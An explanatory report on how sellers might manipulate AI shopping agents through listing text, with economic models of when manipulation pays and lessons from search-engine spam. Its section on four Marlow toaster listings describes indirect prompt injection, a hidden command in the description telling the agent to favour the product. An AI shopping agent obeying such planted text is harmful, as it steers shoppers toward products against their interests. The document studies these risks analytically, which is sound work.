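# Seller Incentives to Manipulate AI Shopping Agents Through Listing Content

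## How AI shopping agents choose products and what sellers can write

An AI shopping agent is software built on a language model that finds, compares, recommends or buys products for a person. Amazon runs one, Alexa for Shopping, in its own store, while OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work across many shops. All of them depend on listing content, which is everything a seller supplies about a product: the title, description, attributes, images and linked pages. A seller who words that content to suit the agent can gain sales without changing the product or its price. Some of this wording only makes the facts clearer, some is false, and some consists of commands to the software that shoppers are not meant to see.

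Sellers have long used search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of changing web content so that a search engine ranks it higher. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing content so that a system built on a language model ranks it higher or cites or recommends it more often. Neither term implies deceit. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies by Martinez (2026), Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in November 2023.

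### From request to checkout

When a shopper asks for a product, the system first retrieves a short list of candidates from a catalogue or the web. A language model then puts them in order, a step called re-ranking. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides a test collection built around these two steps, with 13,746 shopping requests adapted from a Reddit forum about durable goods and ten Amazon listings for each. One request comes from a buyer who is unhappy with their current toaster, does not want another $25 model, would resent paying $100 for something no better, and wants a machine that "won't ruin my toast or eject it onto the floor". The ten candidates include a DeLonghi with self-adjusting bread grips, a T-fal with a "high-lift system", a retro Smeg with self-centering racks and a Dualit whose listing mentions its gloss and matte finishes.

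A system can check a budget or a brand against a data field, but no field records whether a toaster throws its toast. The re-ranker has to infer this from phrases about grips, racks and levers in the seller's description. Longer requests give sellers more opportunities to influence the ranking, because each extra wish is one more that a description can appear to satisfy. Requests in the collection average about 59 words, compared with about three in two older product-search datasets. The candidates also tend to be close substitutes. When one author checked 100 requests by hand, 8.8 of the ten products were relevant on average.

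Wording helps only a product that has reached the short list. Bagga and colleagues hold the ten candidates fixed and study only re-ranking, and most GEO research does something similar. As Martinez stresses, the experiments give good evidence that a text the model has already been given can change its answer, but much less evidence that rewriting a text makes it more likely to be given to the model.

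*Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, an OpenAI help page, lists the inputs ChatGPT uses to choose products: structured data, such as price and description, from merchants and other providers; other third-party content; the model's answers from before it looked at any search results; and OpenAI's safety standards and product policies. The shopper adds a request and any saved preferences. For the toaster, the seller wrote the description, past buyers and reviewers wrote the opinions, and OpenAI wrote the rules.

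Sellers can supply more of a listing than its title and description. Merchants can send OpenAI a product feed, a file with one row for each item, and OpenAI's *Product feed schema* defines the columns. The merchant fills in a title of up to about 150 characters and a description of up to about 5,000, which OpenAI asks to be factual. The merchant can also fill in optional columns for the average star rating and the number of reviews. According to OpenAI's help page, the company does not verify reviews or ratings.

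When an agent recommends products, it writes its own text. ChatGPT may shorten titles and descriptions, summarise reviews from public websites and add labels such as "Budget-friendly", which OpenAI describes as neither guaranteed nor verified. A shopper may therefore never read the sentence in a listing that led the agent to rank a toaster first. An absurd boast can put off a buyer who reads it on an ordinary product page, but an agent may be swayed by the boast and recommend the product without repeating it.

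Once the shopper selects a toaster, ChatGPT uses a second, simpler ranking to choose which shops to list for it. It orders them by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or main seller, so a seller's data affect this ranking more than its prose does.

Checkout usually takes place on the merchant's own site. The exception at OpenAI is ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID, and the card network issues a substitute card number for it. This process protects the card but doesn't verify the listing's claims about the product, such as a toaster's warranty.

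### Who runs the ranking and who can punish a seller

Amazon says its shopping assistant draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and the wider web. The company also has extensive control over its sellers, because it hosts and ranks their listings, takes the orders and handles returns. If a product description turns out to be false, Amazon can remove the listing or close the seller's account, and many sellers do most of their business through that account.

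A company that runs an independent shopping agent has less power over sellers than a marketplace does. OpenAI ranks the products in ChatGPT and can stop showing one, and users can report products that break its policies, but the seller's shop stays open and keeps its other customers. If the persuasive text is on a web page, OpenAI may have no relationship with its writer. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, automatically sends its merchants' product data to ChatGPT, so OpenAI ranks their products while Shopify hosts their shops.

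Google is an intermediate case. According to Rithum, which sells e-commerce software to brands, Gemini and Google's AI Mode get product data through Merchant Center, the feed most brands already maintain for Google. If this third-party account is right, Google controls the feed and the ranking but not the shop.

The trade publication P2PI reports that Amazon's assistant now also shows products that Amazon does not sell, some with a "Buy For Me" button. The shops it ranks for these products may have no Amazon seller account, so Amazon might not be able to penalize them for manipulative listings by closing one.

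The way product text reaches ChatGPT changed abruptly in July 2026. Search Engine Land's *New finding* had earlier traced 83% of the products in ChatGPT's carousels to Google Shopping, which suggests that copy written for Google was reaching ChatGPT's users indirectly. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (2026) then reported that on July 10 the share of recommendations coming from merchant feeds rose from about 8% to about 62%. The figures come from Profound, a firm that runs its customers' prompts through ChatGPT every day and reads the network logs, so they don't describe real shoppers' sessions. Of the 687 businesses in the sample, 450 lost at least a third of their visibility within days, while the ten most-referenced stores' share of references rose from 22.5% to 41.8%. A change in retrieval, which sellers don't control, is a more likely cause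 than all these businesses rewriting their listings in the same week.

Manipulation through a feed is easier to trace but may be harder to notice. A merchant has to apply for direct access, so OpenAI knows who sent the text. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that since November 10, verified businesses can also edit their own catalogue, price and availability details in ChatGPT. But shoppers do not browse feeds, so a strange sentence that might catch a customer's eye on a web page may have no human reader in a feed.

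Sellers also have to trust that the ranking is impartial. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* stated that OpenAI's partnerships did not influence product results, a line that Search Engine Journal quoted in September 2026. The current version omits that line but still states that the results are not ads. The deletion does not prove that partners now rank higher, but sellers can no longer cite the line as a public commitment.

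### Deployment in late 2026

Amazon reports the most shopping use. More than 300 million customers used its earlier assistant, Rufus, in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). In May 2026 Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping and began placing AI answers in the main search bar by default (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). By the end of October the company counted more than 400 million customers over the previous 12 months (Constantin, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, 2026). The two totals may not be comparable, because someone who types an ordinary search can now get an AI answer without asking for one. According to Amazon, the assistant can add items to a cart and buy an item automatically when its price falls to a target the customer has set.

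ChatGPT has more users, but there is no comparable count of how many use it to shop. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week for all purposes. OpenAI's first attempt at selling inside the chat, Instant Checkout, did not last. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (March 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the feature was not flexible enough. It sent buyers to merchants' own checkouts instead and focused on helping people find products. By then, Target, Best Buy, Wayfair and other large retailers had connected their catalogues to ChatGPT.

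Payment by agent returned on a small scale on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet. The wallet works through dots, OpenAI's agents for carrying out tasks, and is available only to US Pro subscribers. In Germany, dots can research offers and fill shopping baskets with partners including the comparison site Check24 (Gehl, 2026, *OpenAI nutzt vier deutsche Digitalplattformen für KI-Helfer dots*).

Amazon does not let outside agents buy on its site, and in September it blocked Muse, a Meta agent that works across many shops. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that few customers shop through such agents yet because the experience is "still not great". Jassy has an obvious interest in that view, and Meta says that shopping is already the top use of Muse. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security firm Cheq recorded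 a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after Muse and another consumer agent, Instinct, came out, though agents remained a small fraction of total traffic. Cheq also has an interest in its claim, because it sells tools for verifying agents.

Agents already recommend products to very large numbers of people, but outside Amazon's own store a person still makes or approves most purchases. For now, sellers mainly stand to gain a recommendation.

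### One toaster, four listings

A hypothetical toaster, the Marlow T2, costs $64 and has two wide slots, a lever that lifts small slices clear, and a two-year warranty. Its 310 reviews average 3.9 stars. The current listing reads "2-slice toaster, 900 W, stainless steel", which is accurate but gives a re-ranker almost nothing to match against the shopper's request. The seller could rewrite the listing in four ways.

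| Kind of text | What the new listing contains | Is it true? | Can shoppers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rewriting | "Two wide slots take thick bread and bagels. A high-lift lever raises small slices clear of the slot. Two-year warranty." | Yes | Yes |
| Vague praise | "A toaster of outstanding quality for people who care about breakfast." | Too vague to check | Yes |
| False claim | A ten-year warranty and a design award, neither of which exists | No | Yes |
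| Hidden instruction | A command addressed to the AI, in lettering that blends into the page, to favour the Marlow | A command is neither true nor false | No |

All four go into the same description field or web page, and the re-ranker receives them in the same form. A language model takes in its operator's instructions, the shopper's request and the ten listings as one run of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority and to treat the rest as material to judge, but the format doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. The fourth Marlow listing exploits this weakness through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model will later read on someone else's behalf, hoping the model will obey them. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never takes part in the conversation.

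All four texts are meant to raise a product's rank, so the seller's motive does not distinguish them. Martinez proposes judging them by whether they are truthful, whether the rewrite preserves the meaning, whether there is disclosure, and whether they contain hidden instructions.

Requiring listings to be true rules out a false warranty claim, but a model that reads only the seller's text cannot detect one. It needs outside information, such as the warranty document. Requiring all listing text to be visible to shoppers rules out hidden commands. Software can check a web page for them by comparing what the page displays with what the model receives, but a product feed may have no displayed version to compare.

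To pass the disclosure test, a text must let readers tell who is behind it and what interest they have. An ordinary product description passes because everyone knows the seller wrote it. A "best toasters of the year" page that Marlow secretly paid for fails, even if every sentence on it is true and visible. Vague praise passes all three tests, and whether it should affect a ranking is more a question of the agent's quality than of the seller's honesty.

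The visibility test does not fit every case. Web pages legitimately contain text that most visitors never see, such as the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. A seller could also write a command to the AI in text that shoppers can see, and it would still be an attempt to give orders to someone else's agent.

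## When manipulating a listing pays: economic models

Manipulating a listing pays when the profit it adds exceeds the punishment the seller can expect. Over one month the condition is:

*extra sales × margin per sale − cost of the text > chance of detection × value lost if caught*

The value lost is mostly the future profit of the seller's account, which the seller forfeits when a marketplace closes it.

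In the Marlow toaster example, suppose agents make 1,000 toaster purchases a month and a manipulative description raises Marlow's share of them by 4 percentage points (all figures here are invented). Marlow makes 40 extra sales at a margin of $8, or $320. Writing and updating the text costs $5, which leaves $315 a month. If Marlow's account is worth $30,000, the company breaks even when the monthly chance of detection is about 1% (315 divided by 30,000). If the account is worth $500, the break-even chance is 63%.

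Enforcement that deters an established brand may therefore not deter a seller with a disposable account. Suppose the marketplace catches 10% of manipulators each month. The owner of the $30,000 account faces an expected loss of $3,000 for a gain of $315, while the owner of the $500 account expects to lose only $50 for the same gain. Even at 30% detection, a seller who pays $500 to replace each closed account still clears $165 a month on average. Deterrence depends as much on the cost of opening a new account as on the chance of catching the old one.

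Some promoters already work through large numbers of accounts. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a paid promotion network across three Chinese platforms for user-written content and found 1,985 linked accounts, a number that kept growing, with an inferred 466,357 promotional placements, or about 235 per account. Checking content alone proved insufficient, and the study concludes that a proper defence also needs signals about accounts and platforms. These accounts publish articles for paying clients and do not sell the products, so closing one does not affect the client's shop.

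In the Marlow example, truthful rewriting breaks no rule, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero and the rewrite pays as soon as it earns back its $5. A false warranty adds the risk of punishment and also reduces the margin, because some buyers will claim on the warranty or return the toaster. A hidden instruction contains no promise to the buyer, so it doesn't lead to such claims or returns, and its cost depends almost entirely on whether the platform finds it.

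### Why one text can sway many purchases

The left-hand side grows with the number of purchases that agents make, while the text costs about the same. At 10,000 purchases a month, the same 4-point gain would bring Marlow $3,195. If the account's value stayed at $30,000, the break-even chance of detection would rise from about 1% to nearly 11%.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that shoppers who delegate to the same AI system become a single predictable target. A phrase that influences one copy of a model will tend to influence the others, whereas a sales pitch aimed at people rarely scales so well because people differ. The seller can also test wordings privately on the model before publishing any. Published attack experiments cost roughly $15, $50 or $450 in model fees, depending on the provider, according to figures collected by Hu (2025) in *Dynamics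 of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*.

Copies of the same model do not all give the same answer, because shoppers ask for different things and the model's output is partly random. But because they share a model, one update can wipe out a seller's gain everywhere on the same day. A platform that has found one manipulative text can also search for every reuse of it.

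### When rivals can retaliate

The one-seller condition leaves out competitors, who can manipulate their listings too. Hu models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two sellers of identical goods. In each round both sellers decide, at the same time, whether to attack the ranking or to hold back. The market is worth 1 per round, and five quantities determine what happens:

- *p*, the attack success rate, is the probability that an attack changes the ranking in the attacker's favour.
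- *c* is the cost of an attack, as a fraction of one round's market.
- β is what remains of the market's value when both attacks succeed. Conflicting manipulations make the answers worse, and users lose trust in them.
- δ is patience, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round.
- The sellers' own choices are the fifth, and each seller sees what the other chose once the round ends.

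The table gives the payoff to the seller named in the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | 1/2 | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| Seller attacks | (1 + *p*)/2 − *c* | 1/2 − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* |

If neither of the two sellers attacks, each gets half the market. If only one attacks, it takes the whole market when the attack works and keeps half when it fails. When the attack cost *c* is small enough, each seller does better in any single round by attacking, whatever the rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked.

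Repetition can rescue restraint. Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, and from then on attacks forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Breaking the truce gains *p*/2 − *c* in the first round. It then costs (1 − β)*p*²/2 + *c* in every later round, because both sellers are now attacking. Adding up the later losses, with each round discounted by δ, and comparing the total with the first gain gives Hu's condition for restraint:

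δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − β)*p*²)

Patient sellers hold back, and so do sellers who face expensive attacks or a market that mutual attacks would ruin.

Lowering the success rate of attacks can make attacking pay. Suppose δ = 0.6, β = 0.2 and *c* = 0.02. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.56 and the sellers hold back. If a better defence cuts the success rate to 40%, the right-hand side rises to 0.68 and attacking pays. The defence weakens the retaliation more than the initial attack, because the first-round gain shrinks in proportion to *p*, while the damage to the market, which requires both attacks to succeed, shrinks in proportion to *p*². With these numbers, attacking pays at any success rate between about 12% and 72%.

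Hu then lets attackers choose how strong an attack to make, up to a limit set by the platform's defence. In the example, the most profitable success rate is about 42%, so lowering the limit from 90% to 50% changes nothing. Hu calls such ranges "futile defense regions". To restore restraint in this example, the platform would have to lower the limit below about 12%.

These results are more fragile than they look. If sellers can choose a weaker attack, they would not have held back at 90%, so the paradox of the harmful defence and the futile region describe different situations. The formula also assumes that a seller who attacks mildly will meet equally mild retaliation, but a rival has no reason to limit its response. The stakes in the example are also low, since attacking is worth at most about 4% more than holding back.

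The paradox also depends on the threat of endless retaliation. Hu analyzes a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, in which a seller answers one attack with one attack. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1 − 2*c*/*p*. At a constant cost, lowering the success rate always lowers this threshold, from 0.96 at a 90% success rate to 0.90 at 40%, for example. A platform cannot know which strategy its sellers follow, if any, so it has no reason based on this model to leave an effective attack alone.

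Hu's analysis of cheap attacks is the part most relevant to shopping agents. In the Marlow example, $5 buys a text aimed at a market worth $8,000 a month in profit, so *c* is about 0.0006. With *c* this close to zero, the condition for restraint is roughly δ ≥ 1/(1 + (1 − β)*p*), and this threshold rises towards 1 as the success rate *p* falls. An attack that works one time in ten still tempts any seller whose patience, δ, is below about 0.9. Making attacks more expensive helps deter them in every version of the model, but a one-time cost, such as developing a template, deters less than a cost that recurs with each attack.

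A seller's patience here depends on the interest rate and on whether the seller expects to still have an account when future profits arrive. If a round lasts a month, δ = 0.6 would be unrealistically low for an established manufacturer but reasonable for someone who expects a marketplace to close the account within weeks. When the two sellers differ, Hu finds that the one more tempted to manipulate determines whether the truce holds. A single seller with a disposable account among the candidates could therefore be enough to break it.

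#### What sellers can see of each other

In Hu's model, sellers observe every attack, whereas real sellers see only their own rank, traffic and sales and have to guess the rest. Hu acknowledges this and presents perfect monitoring as the most favourable case for restraint, since noisy signals make it harder to punish the right party.

Sellers in this market have great difficulty telling a rival's manipulation from other causes of lost visibility. The July 2026 change in ChatGPT's product sources cost many businesses much of their visibility within days. A seller who blamed a rival for that loss and retaliated would have started a conflict over a change in retrieval. Real manipulation can also go unanswered, because competitors can't see a hidden instruction in a product feed. Fear of retaliation is therefore a weak reason to expect sellers to keep their listings honest.

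#### Identical goods and many sellers

Treating products as identical is more accurate for toasters than for most goods, because the toasters that match a given request tend to be close substitutes. When they do differ, makers of worse toasters have more to gain from manipulation. A toaster that already wins 60% of purchases can gain at most 40 percentage points, while a poor one that wins 2% can gain up to 98. The maker of the popular toaster also has a valuable account to lose, and the maker of the poor one probably has less at risk. The equal split in Hu's table leaves out this difference, which matters because the success of poor products harms shoppers most.

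A model with only two sellers is also too small. In Hu's version with more players, a lone successful attacker still takes the whole market, but a seller who holds back gets only one share, which is a tenth when there are ten candidates. The incentive to attack is therefore greater than with two sellers, though it shrinks as more sellers attack and divide the proceeds. For this reason, Martinez rejects forecasts based on experiments in which only one seller changes its text, and recommends testing with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the documents altered.

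Sellers may never settle on a final version of their listings. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who edit their documents to win citations in AI answers and are penalized for straying from what they originally wrote. When the single closest document gets all the credit, some of these games have no stable outcome because at least one publisher can always gain by rewriting. Publishers can also keep rewriting forever when the system retrieves a short list of documents before generating an answer. When credit was spread in proportion to a smooth score, publishers usually did settle in simulations, though this isn't guaranteed. A shopping agent that buys one toaster is close to the winner-takes-all case, so sellers might keep paying for new text indefinitely without any of them gaining a lasting advantage.

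### When the platform also sells rank

Affonso simulates a platform that acts for itself, which Hu's game does not have. Six sellers offer products whose quality runs from 0.90 down to 0.20, at fixed prices from 0.49 down to 0.32. In every round each seller chooses a level of manipulation from 0 to 3 and a bid for prominence from 0 to 2. The platform chooses how much weight the ranking gives to bids instead of quality, which product gets a badge, and whether to display a decoy, an unattractive option that makes another product look good.

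The simulated agent is a formula, not a language model. It scores each product on quality, price and a set of fixed biases, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring products more likely to be picked. Being listed first adds 1.30 to a product's score, and a badge adds 1.20. Each level of manipulation adds up to 0.50, and only the product listed first gets the full amount. Affonso estimates that quality and price together account for a spread of only about 0.15 in scores. Affonso based the position effect on an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

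The platform and the sellers start ignorant and learn by trial and error which choices earn them more. Each run lasts 20,000 rounds, and Affonso averages the results of 100 runs. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change | Platform revenue | Seller profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, no manipulation) | 0.303 | – | 0.000 | 0.326 |
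| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% | 0.003 | 0.324 |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% | 0.000 | 0.315 |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% | 0.027 | 0.256 |

When both sides learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects simply added up. Affonso calls this pattern "vertical tacit collusion". The platform decides which products appear where the agent is most easily swayed, and the sellers' text turns those positions into sales, without the two sides needing to communicate.

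Sellers as a group lose 21.5% of their profit in the process. The best seller's profit falls by 41%, but the worst seller's more than triples, from 0.015 to 0.050. This fits the one-seller condition, in which the seller with the least to protect stands to gain the most.

#### The jump at full bid weight

To isolate the ranking's effect, Affonso fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. At weights of 0, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67, the sellers' behaviour left consumers 7% to 9% better off. At a weight of 1, where bids alone determine the order, consumers lost 69.2%. The tested weights showed no gradual decline between these outcomes. Affonso concludes that the platform is a gatekeeper, and that giving quality any weight in the ranking keeps sellers' manipulation harmless.

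The size of the jump is somewhat suspect. A winning seller pays 0.30 for each level of its bid, out of a margin of between 0.27 and 0.34. The three worst sellers lose money on every sale they win with a bid, and the best one keeps only 0.04. Few sellers therefore have reason to bid, and in the run where both sides learn, platform revenue of 0.027 implies an average winning bid of 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 2. A ranking based only on bids then produces many ties, and the outcome may depend heavily on how the program breaks them. A run with cheaper bids would better test whether bad sellers reach the top by bidding.

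The platform-only result has a related weakness. When sellers don't learn, they never bid, so the platform earns zero whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. The 27.0% loss shows how much damage a careless ranking can do when the agent is this suggestible, but it isn't evidence of a platform pursuing profit at its customers' expense. The claim that the joint harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms relies on that figure.

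Real marketplaces also earn commission on sales, which the main simulation leaves out. When Affonso adds a 10% commission, the joint harm falls from 37.1% to 14.3%. With a 20% commission, it falls to 10.0%.

#### Advertising as a signal of quality

To explain why shoppers would gain when sellers manipulate listings, Affonso appeals to a theory of advertising that Phillip Nelson set out in 1974 and Richard Kihlstrom and Michael Riordan formalized in 1984. Buyers often can't judge a product until they have used it. A firm that spends heavily on advertising recovers the money only if customers like the product enough to return, so the spending suggests quality even if the advertisement contains no facts. In Affonso's account, better sellers earn more per sale and can put more into their descriptions, so the most heavily optimized listing tends to belong to the best product.

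The simulation doesn't contain this mechanism, because sellers of good and bad products alike pay for bids but not for manipulation, and customers never return. Consumer surplus rises simply because manipulation works best for the product in first place, and a ranking by quality puts the best product there. If all six sellers manipulate at the maximum level, Affonso's choice formula gives a consumer surplus about 11% above the baseline, close to the reported 9.6%, even though the manipulation carries no information about which product is better.

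Advertising works as a signal of quality only if it costs bad sellers more than good ones or earns them less. A page of persuasive text from a language model costs every seller about the same few dollars. Repeat purchases could still reward good sellers, but many people will not buy another toaster for years. A platform can create the missing difference by checking warranties and punishing false claims. A seller who falsely advertises a ten-year warranty then risks losing its account, while an honest seller pays only for repairs, which makes the claim credible. Disposable accounts weaken this deterrent too, because their owners have little to lose.

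#### Biases and prices that stay fixed

Affonso's agent never improves, while real developers revise their models. Cutting all the biases by 75% lowers the joint harm from 37.1% to 10.9%, and removing them eliminates it. But Affonso measures each loss against a fair market with the same agent, and this agent gives so little weight to quality that without its biases it chooses nearly at random. The published parameters imply a consumer surplus of about 0.14 for an unbiased agent, below the 0.191 consumers get when the platform and the sellers both exploit the biased one. In the fair market, the agent does well mainly because it relies on a ranking and a badge that are honest. Removing that reliance helps consumers only if the agent also gets better at judging products.

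*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) examines a case that Affonso does not cover, in which content creators repeatedly optimize against a platform that adapts to them. Experiments that run whole markets with real language models provide another check on the formula.

Affonso's simulation also holds prices fixed, although sellers could respond to an agent by changing them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) studies three products of different quality and an unbiased agent that always selects the best product for the buyer at the posted prices. Prices can rise even with this agent. Human shoppers in the model sometimes underweight differences in quality, which holds prices down, whereas the agent gives those differences full weight, so the seller of a better product can charge more for it. A seller whose product the agent favours may therefore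 take part of the gain as a higher margin instead of extra sales. The $8 in the Marlow example would then change, and consumers could lose even when the agent picks the right toaster.

### When listing text stops being informative

If every seller can produce equally convincing text for $5, buyers can no longer use the text to tell good products from bad ones. George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" explains how bad products can then drive good ones out of the market.

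Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a durable toaster is worth $90 to a buyer and costs $70 to make, while a flimsy one is worth $40 and costs $25. Half the toasters on sale are durable. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $65. At that price the maker of durable toasters loses $5 on each sale, so it leaves the market. Only flimsy toasters remain, and buyers who realise this pay at most $40. Buyers would have paid enough for the durable toaster if they could have recognised it. Since they can't, its maker stays only if at least 60% of the toasters are durable.

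No study has yet shown this happening to product listings. The closest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs and applicants write a proposal for each one. A proposal tailored to the job used to be a sign of ability, because tailoring took effort and abler workers found it easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what employers would pay for tailoring. Before language models, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less. After language models spread, that premium fell sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted who would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In that simulation, the ablest fifth of workers got hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

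Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website before and after it gave some members a tool that writes proposals with one click, in April 2023. People who had written the least tailored proposals improved the most. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell further among experienced employers. Employers relied more on reputation scores instead, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Total hiring didn't measurably change, so the market did not unravel as Akerlof described, at least within the five months studied.

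The problem could be worse with shopping agents than with these employers, who stopped rewarding good writing once they noticed it had become easy to produce. An agent with fixed habits keeps rewarding persuasive text until its developer changes the model. Buyers in Akerlof's market protect themselves by paying less, but a shopper who trusts the agent doesn't know there is a reason to pay less, and may pay the full $90 for the flimsy toaster.

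AI writing tools can also leave honest sellers worse off even when buyers can still judge quality correctly. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants of high and low ability who can buy AI help with their writing. Because the help saves weaker applicants more effort, stronger ones have to produce more to stand out. The reader may still identify everyone correctly, but the extra work can outweigh what the AI saved. In other cases, standing out takes too much effort, and both groups submit the same thing. If sellers are in the same position, the maker of a durable toaster would have to pay for longer and more polished listings just to keep its place.

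In Vaccari's model, strong applicants can also offer evidence that AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial. For a toaster, the equivalent might be an independent durability test. More of this evidence usually helps, but in some cases a greater capacity to verify leads the AI provider to change its prices and serve the weaker applicants instead of the stronger ones, and the reader then learns less.

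*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which sets up an experimental lemons market for AI systems, points out that in theory even a badge can protect users if it reliably marks the bad systems. An agent reading the Marlow listing can already get similar information from the toaster's 310 reviews, if they are genuine. A better toaster released last week has no reviews. If agents respond to easily written text by relying on reputation, as the employers on Freelancer.com did, they will be harder to fool, but new sellers will find it harder to get their first sale.

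## What search engine spam showed about sellers and ranking systems

Sellers were writing for ranking software decades before AI shopping agents existed. Search engine spam is content that gets a page ranked higher in search results than its usefulness deserves. Its history shows what real sellers did when software decided which shops people saw. It also provides estimates of quantities that the economic models have to assume, such as the value of a higher ranking, the cost of getting it and the loss when someone intervenes.

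### Keywords, links and cloaking

Early search engines ranked a page largely by how often it contained the searcher's words. Sellers exploited this through keyword stuffing, or repeating a phrase such as "cheap toaster" far more often than any reader would want, sometimes in white text on a white background. This cost almost nothing because the seller controlled the whole page.

Google, founded in 1998, relied heavily on a signal that sellers did not control. Its PageRank formula scores a page higher when other pages link to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked. The wording of a link also helps Google work out what the target page is about. A seller who wanted to cheat now had to pay other sites for links or build a network of sites to supply them.

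The best-known case involved J.C. Penney, an American department store chain. During the 2010 holiday season, it rose to the top of Google's results for searches as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "furniture". *Google Punishes J.C. Penney for Gaming Search* (Boulton, 2011) reports that The New York Times found thousands of seemingly unrelated sites linking to Penney, many of which seemed to contain only links. The newspaper took its findings to Google, whose head of webspam, Matt Cutts, confirmed that the links broke the company's guidelines. Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme That Causes Plummeting Rankings* quotes Cutts as saying that Google's algorithms had started to work and that staff had also taken manual action. Penney fell from first to 68th for "living room furniture" between 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. one Wednesday in February 2011, according to The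 Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011).

Ranking first was very valuable. The advertising network Chitika had found that the top result received 34% of Google's traffic on average, about twice as much as the second. Google penalized Penney by lowering its rank only after a newspaper had investigated, and by then the retailer had already made its holiday sales.

Penney had a valuable name to protect, so it seems like a seller that the threat of punishment should deter. It said it hadn't known about the links, and it fired its SEO firm, SearchDex. If that account is true, the people who chose the tactic had less to lose than Penney did. Any brand that hires a contractor to improve its standing with AI agents could have the same problem.

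Google made two broader changes soon afterwards. The Panda update, released later in February 2011, ranked sites with thin or copied content lower, including "content farms" that produced articles in bulk to match popular searches. Google estimated that the update noticeably changed 11.8% of searches in the United States. The Penguin update of April 2012 targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes and affected about 3.1% of searches in English.

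Because a site does not choose who links to it, Penguin made it possible in principle for a seller to lower a rival's rank by buying bad links to the rival's site. In October 2012 Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore spam links instead of demoting the sites that received them. Ignoring the links is safer for innocent sites but deters cheating less, since a cheat who fails loses only what they paid for the links.

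Cloaking, the third technique, works because a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for it, can usually be told apart from a human visitor. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) describes how sellers of counterfeit luxury goods used cloaking. The seller, or a promoter working for the seller, hacks someone else's website that already has a good reputation with Google. The hacked site then gives the crawler a page full of keywords but sends people who click on the search result to the counterfeit shop. Anyone who visits the site directly may see its normal content, so the owner can go months without noticing.

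Google demotes or removes cloaked pages when it finds them, so some promoters began sending the same page to everyone, with code that filled the browser window with the shop. A crawler that did not run the code picked up only the keywords. To catch this version, a search engine has to load each page as a full browser would, which takes much more computing at the scale of the web. It has to do this for every page it checks, while the promoter writes the code only once.

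### Sellers on a price search engine

Pricewatch, a search engine for computer parts, listed offers from cheapest to most expensive, so every seller knew how it ranked them, whereas Google keeps the details of its ranking secret. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, collected Pricewatch's lists for four types of memory module every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. They matched these with daily sales from a retailer that ran two shops on the site. Both shops sold low-, medium- and high-quality versions of each module, and used the cheapest version to compete for a place on the list.

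For one common type of module, the low-quality version had a price elasticity of −24.9, so a 1% rise in price would cut sales by about 25%. Estimates for the four types ranged from −17.4 to −33.1. Most of this sensitivity came from rank. A shop that fell from first to seventh place lost 83% of its sales of the low-quality module. It also lost 66% of its medium-quality sales and 51% of its high-quality sales, although the prices of those versions did not affect its rank. Shoppers used the list to choose a shop and then looked at what else it sold.

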